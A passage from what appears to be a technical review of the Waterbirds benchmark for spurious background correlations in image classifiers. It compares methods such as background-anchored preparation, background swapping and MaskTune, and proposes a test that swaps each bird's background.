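Finally, they freeze the model and train a simple classifier on its embeddings of the Waterbirds training images. As a control, they train another model on the same composites with ordinary class labels instead of anchors.

| Model and preparation | Worst group, 95% usual pairing | Worst group, 100% usual pairing |
|---|---|---|
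| CLIP, none | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| CLIP, control | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| CLIP, BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| SigLIP 2, none | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| SigLIP 2, control | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| SigLIP 2, BAP | 93.2% | 92.7% |

The control shows that the anchors add something beyond the extra pictures. But the 100% pairing applies only to the final classifier. During preparation, the models are given pictures of birds on random backgrounds, which directly breaks the association. The composites also combine CUB birds with Places scenes, the same sources as the test pictures. The result shows that a developer who can cut objects out of pictures does not need photographs of the rare groups, but not that a network can learn the right cue from perfectly correlated data alone.

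The same holds for the background-swapping method, which recombines birds and scenes during training. When the training data has no minority groups, it beats the next-best method by 13.1 points, even though that method, which scores 79.1%, uses exact outlines of all the training birds. Knowing whether each background is land or water makes little difference. The background-swapping method scored 91.7% when it drew replacement backgrounds at random from the whole training set and 92.2% when it first chose land or water with equal probability.

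### Pasted birds and photographed birds

An experiment by Zaazou and Thomas shows that a model can score well on pasted pictures and poorly on real photographs. They replaced the anchors with two random directions, one for each class, and trained the model to map every composite of a class onto its direction. The model still had a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on a test with pasted pictures from the same source, but this fell to 11.7% on a task with real photographs. The model had learned to disregard the random scenes, but it had also lost much of its information about the objects.

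The full method transfers better. It raised SigLIP 2's zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 36.3% to 56.7% at telling bramblings from bulbuls in natural photographs. A classifier trained on the method's embeddings to tell cars from trucks gained 30 points over ordinary CLIP embeddings, although the preparation had included no trucks. These gains make it unlikely that the method merely exploits the edges left by pasting. But 56.7% on natural photographs is still far below the scores of over 90% on Waterbirds.

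MaskTune's results also suggest that progress on Waterbirds may not fully carry over to other datasets. On the corrected Waterbirds dataset, MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy by 5.6 points. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also tested it on ImageNet-9, with objects pasted onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. When the background's class no longer matched the object, the ordinary network lost 14.2 points and the MaskTune network lost 12.5, so most of the dependence on the background's class remained. The networks in the two tests were trained on different data, so the comparison between the tests is only suggestive.

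### Does Waterbirds still separate methods?

The dataset still distinguishes methods that deal with the background from methods that do not. In the paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets, standard training scores 62.6% with the original labels, while the five methods that use group labels in training score between 89.2% and 90.8%. The dataset no longer separates those five, because their 1.6-point range is smaller than the margin of error of about 2.3 points for a single score at this accuracy on a group of 642 pictures.

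The best scores also leave little room for real improvement. If the three mislabelled species limit an accurate network to about 93% on waterbirds, a rise from 92% to 94% on the original labels may mean only that the network has learned the wrong labels for meadowlarks. Researchers who still use Waterbirds should therefore use the corrected version and retrain their baselines on it.

Removing the minority groups from the training set makes the benchmark harder and spreads the scores out again, from 15.1% for last-layer retraining to about 92% for background swapping. But this version mostly tests whether a method can cut the bird out of its background, and the best methods already score above 90%.

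### The same bird on another background

Under Fawkes and Evans's formula, a network that is 90% accurate on every group could still change its answer for up to a fifth of the birds in a class when their background is switched. To find the actual share, researchers have to put the same birds on the other background and compare the network's answers.

Researchers could paste each test bird onto several water scenes and several land scenes, keeping its size and position fixed, and count how often the predicted label changes between water and land. Swaps between scenes of the same type would serve as a control, as in *The Margin Knows the Background*.

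This test avoids several of the problems with worst-group accuracy. It needs no correct labels, so the mislabelled meadowlarks don't affect the result, and it compares each bird with itself. With 1,284 test waterbirds and a true rate of change of 5%, the margin of error would be about ±1.2 percentage points. Some of the scenes should come from categories missing from the training set, such as marshes and grassland, because otherwise a network that had learned to disregard only forests and lakes would appear to ignore all backgrounds.

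The count of changed labels still depends on the threshold. In the example with two thresholds, 21% of waterbirds change their label at 0.6 and 11% at 0, although the background has the same influence at both. Researchers should therefore also report how much each swap changes the network's score before thresholding. They should report accuracy as well, since a network that always outputs "landbird" would pass any test of invariance.
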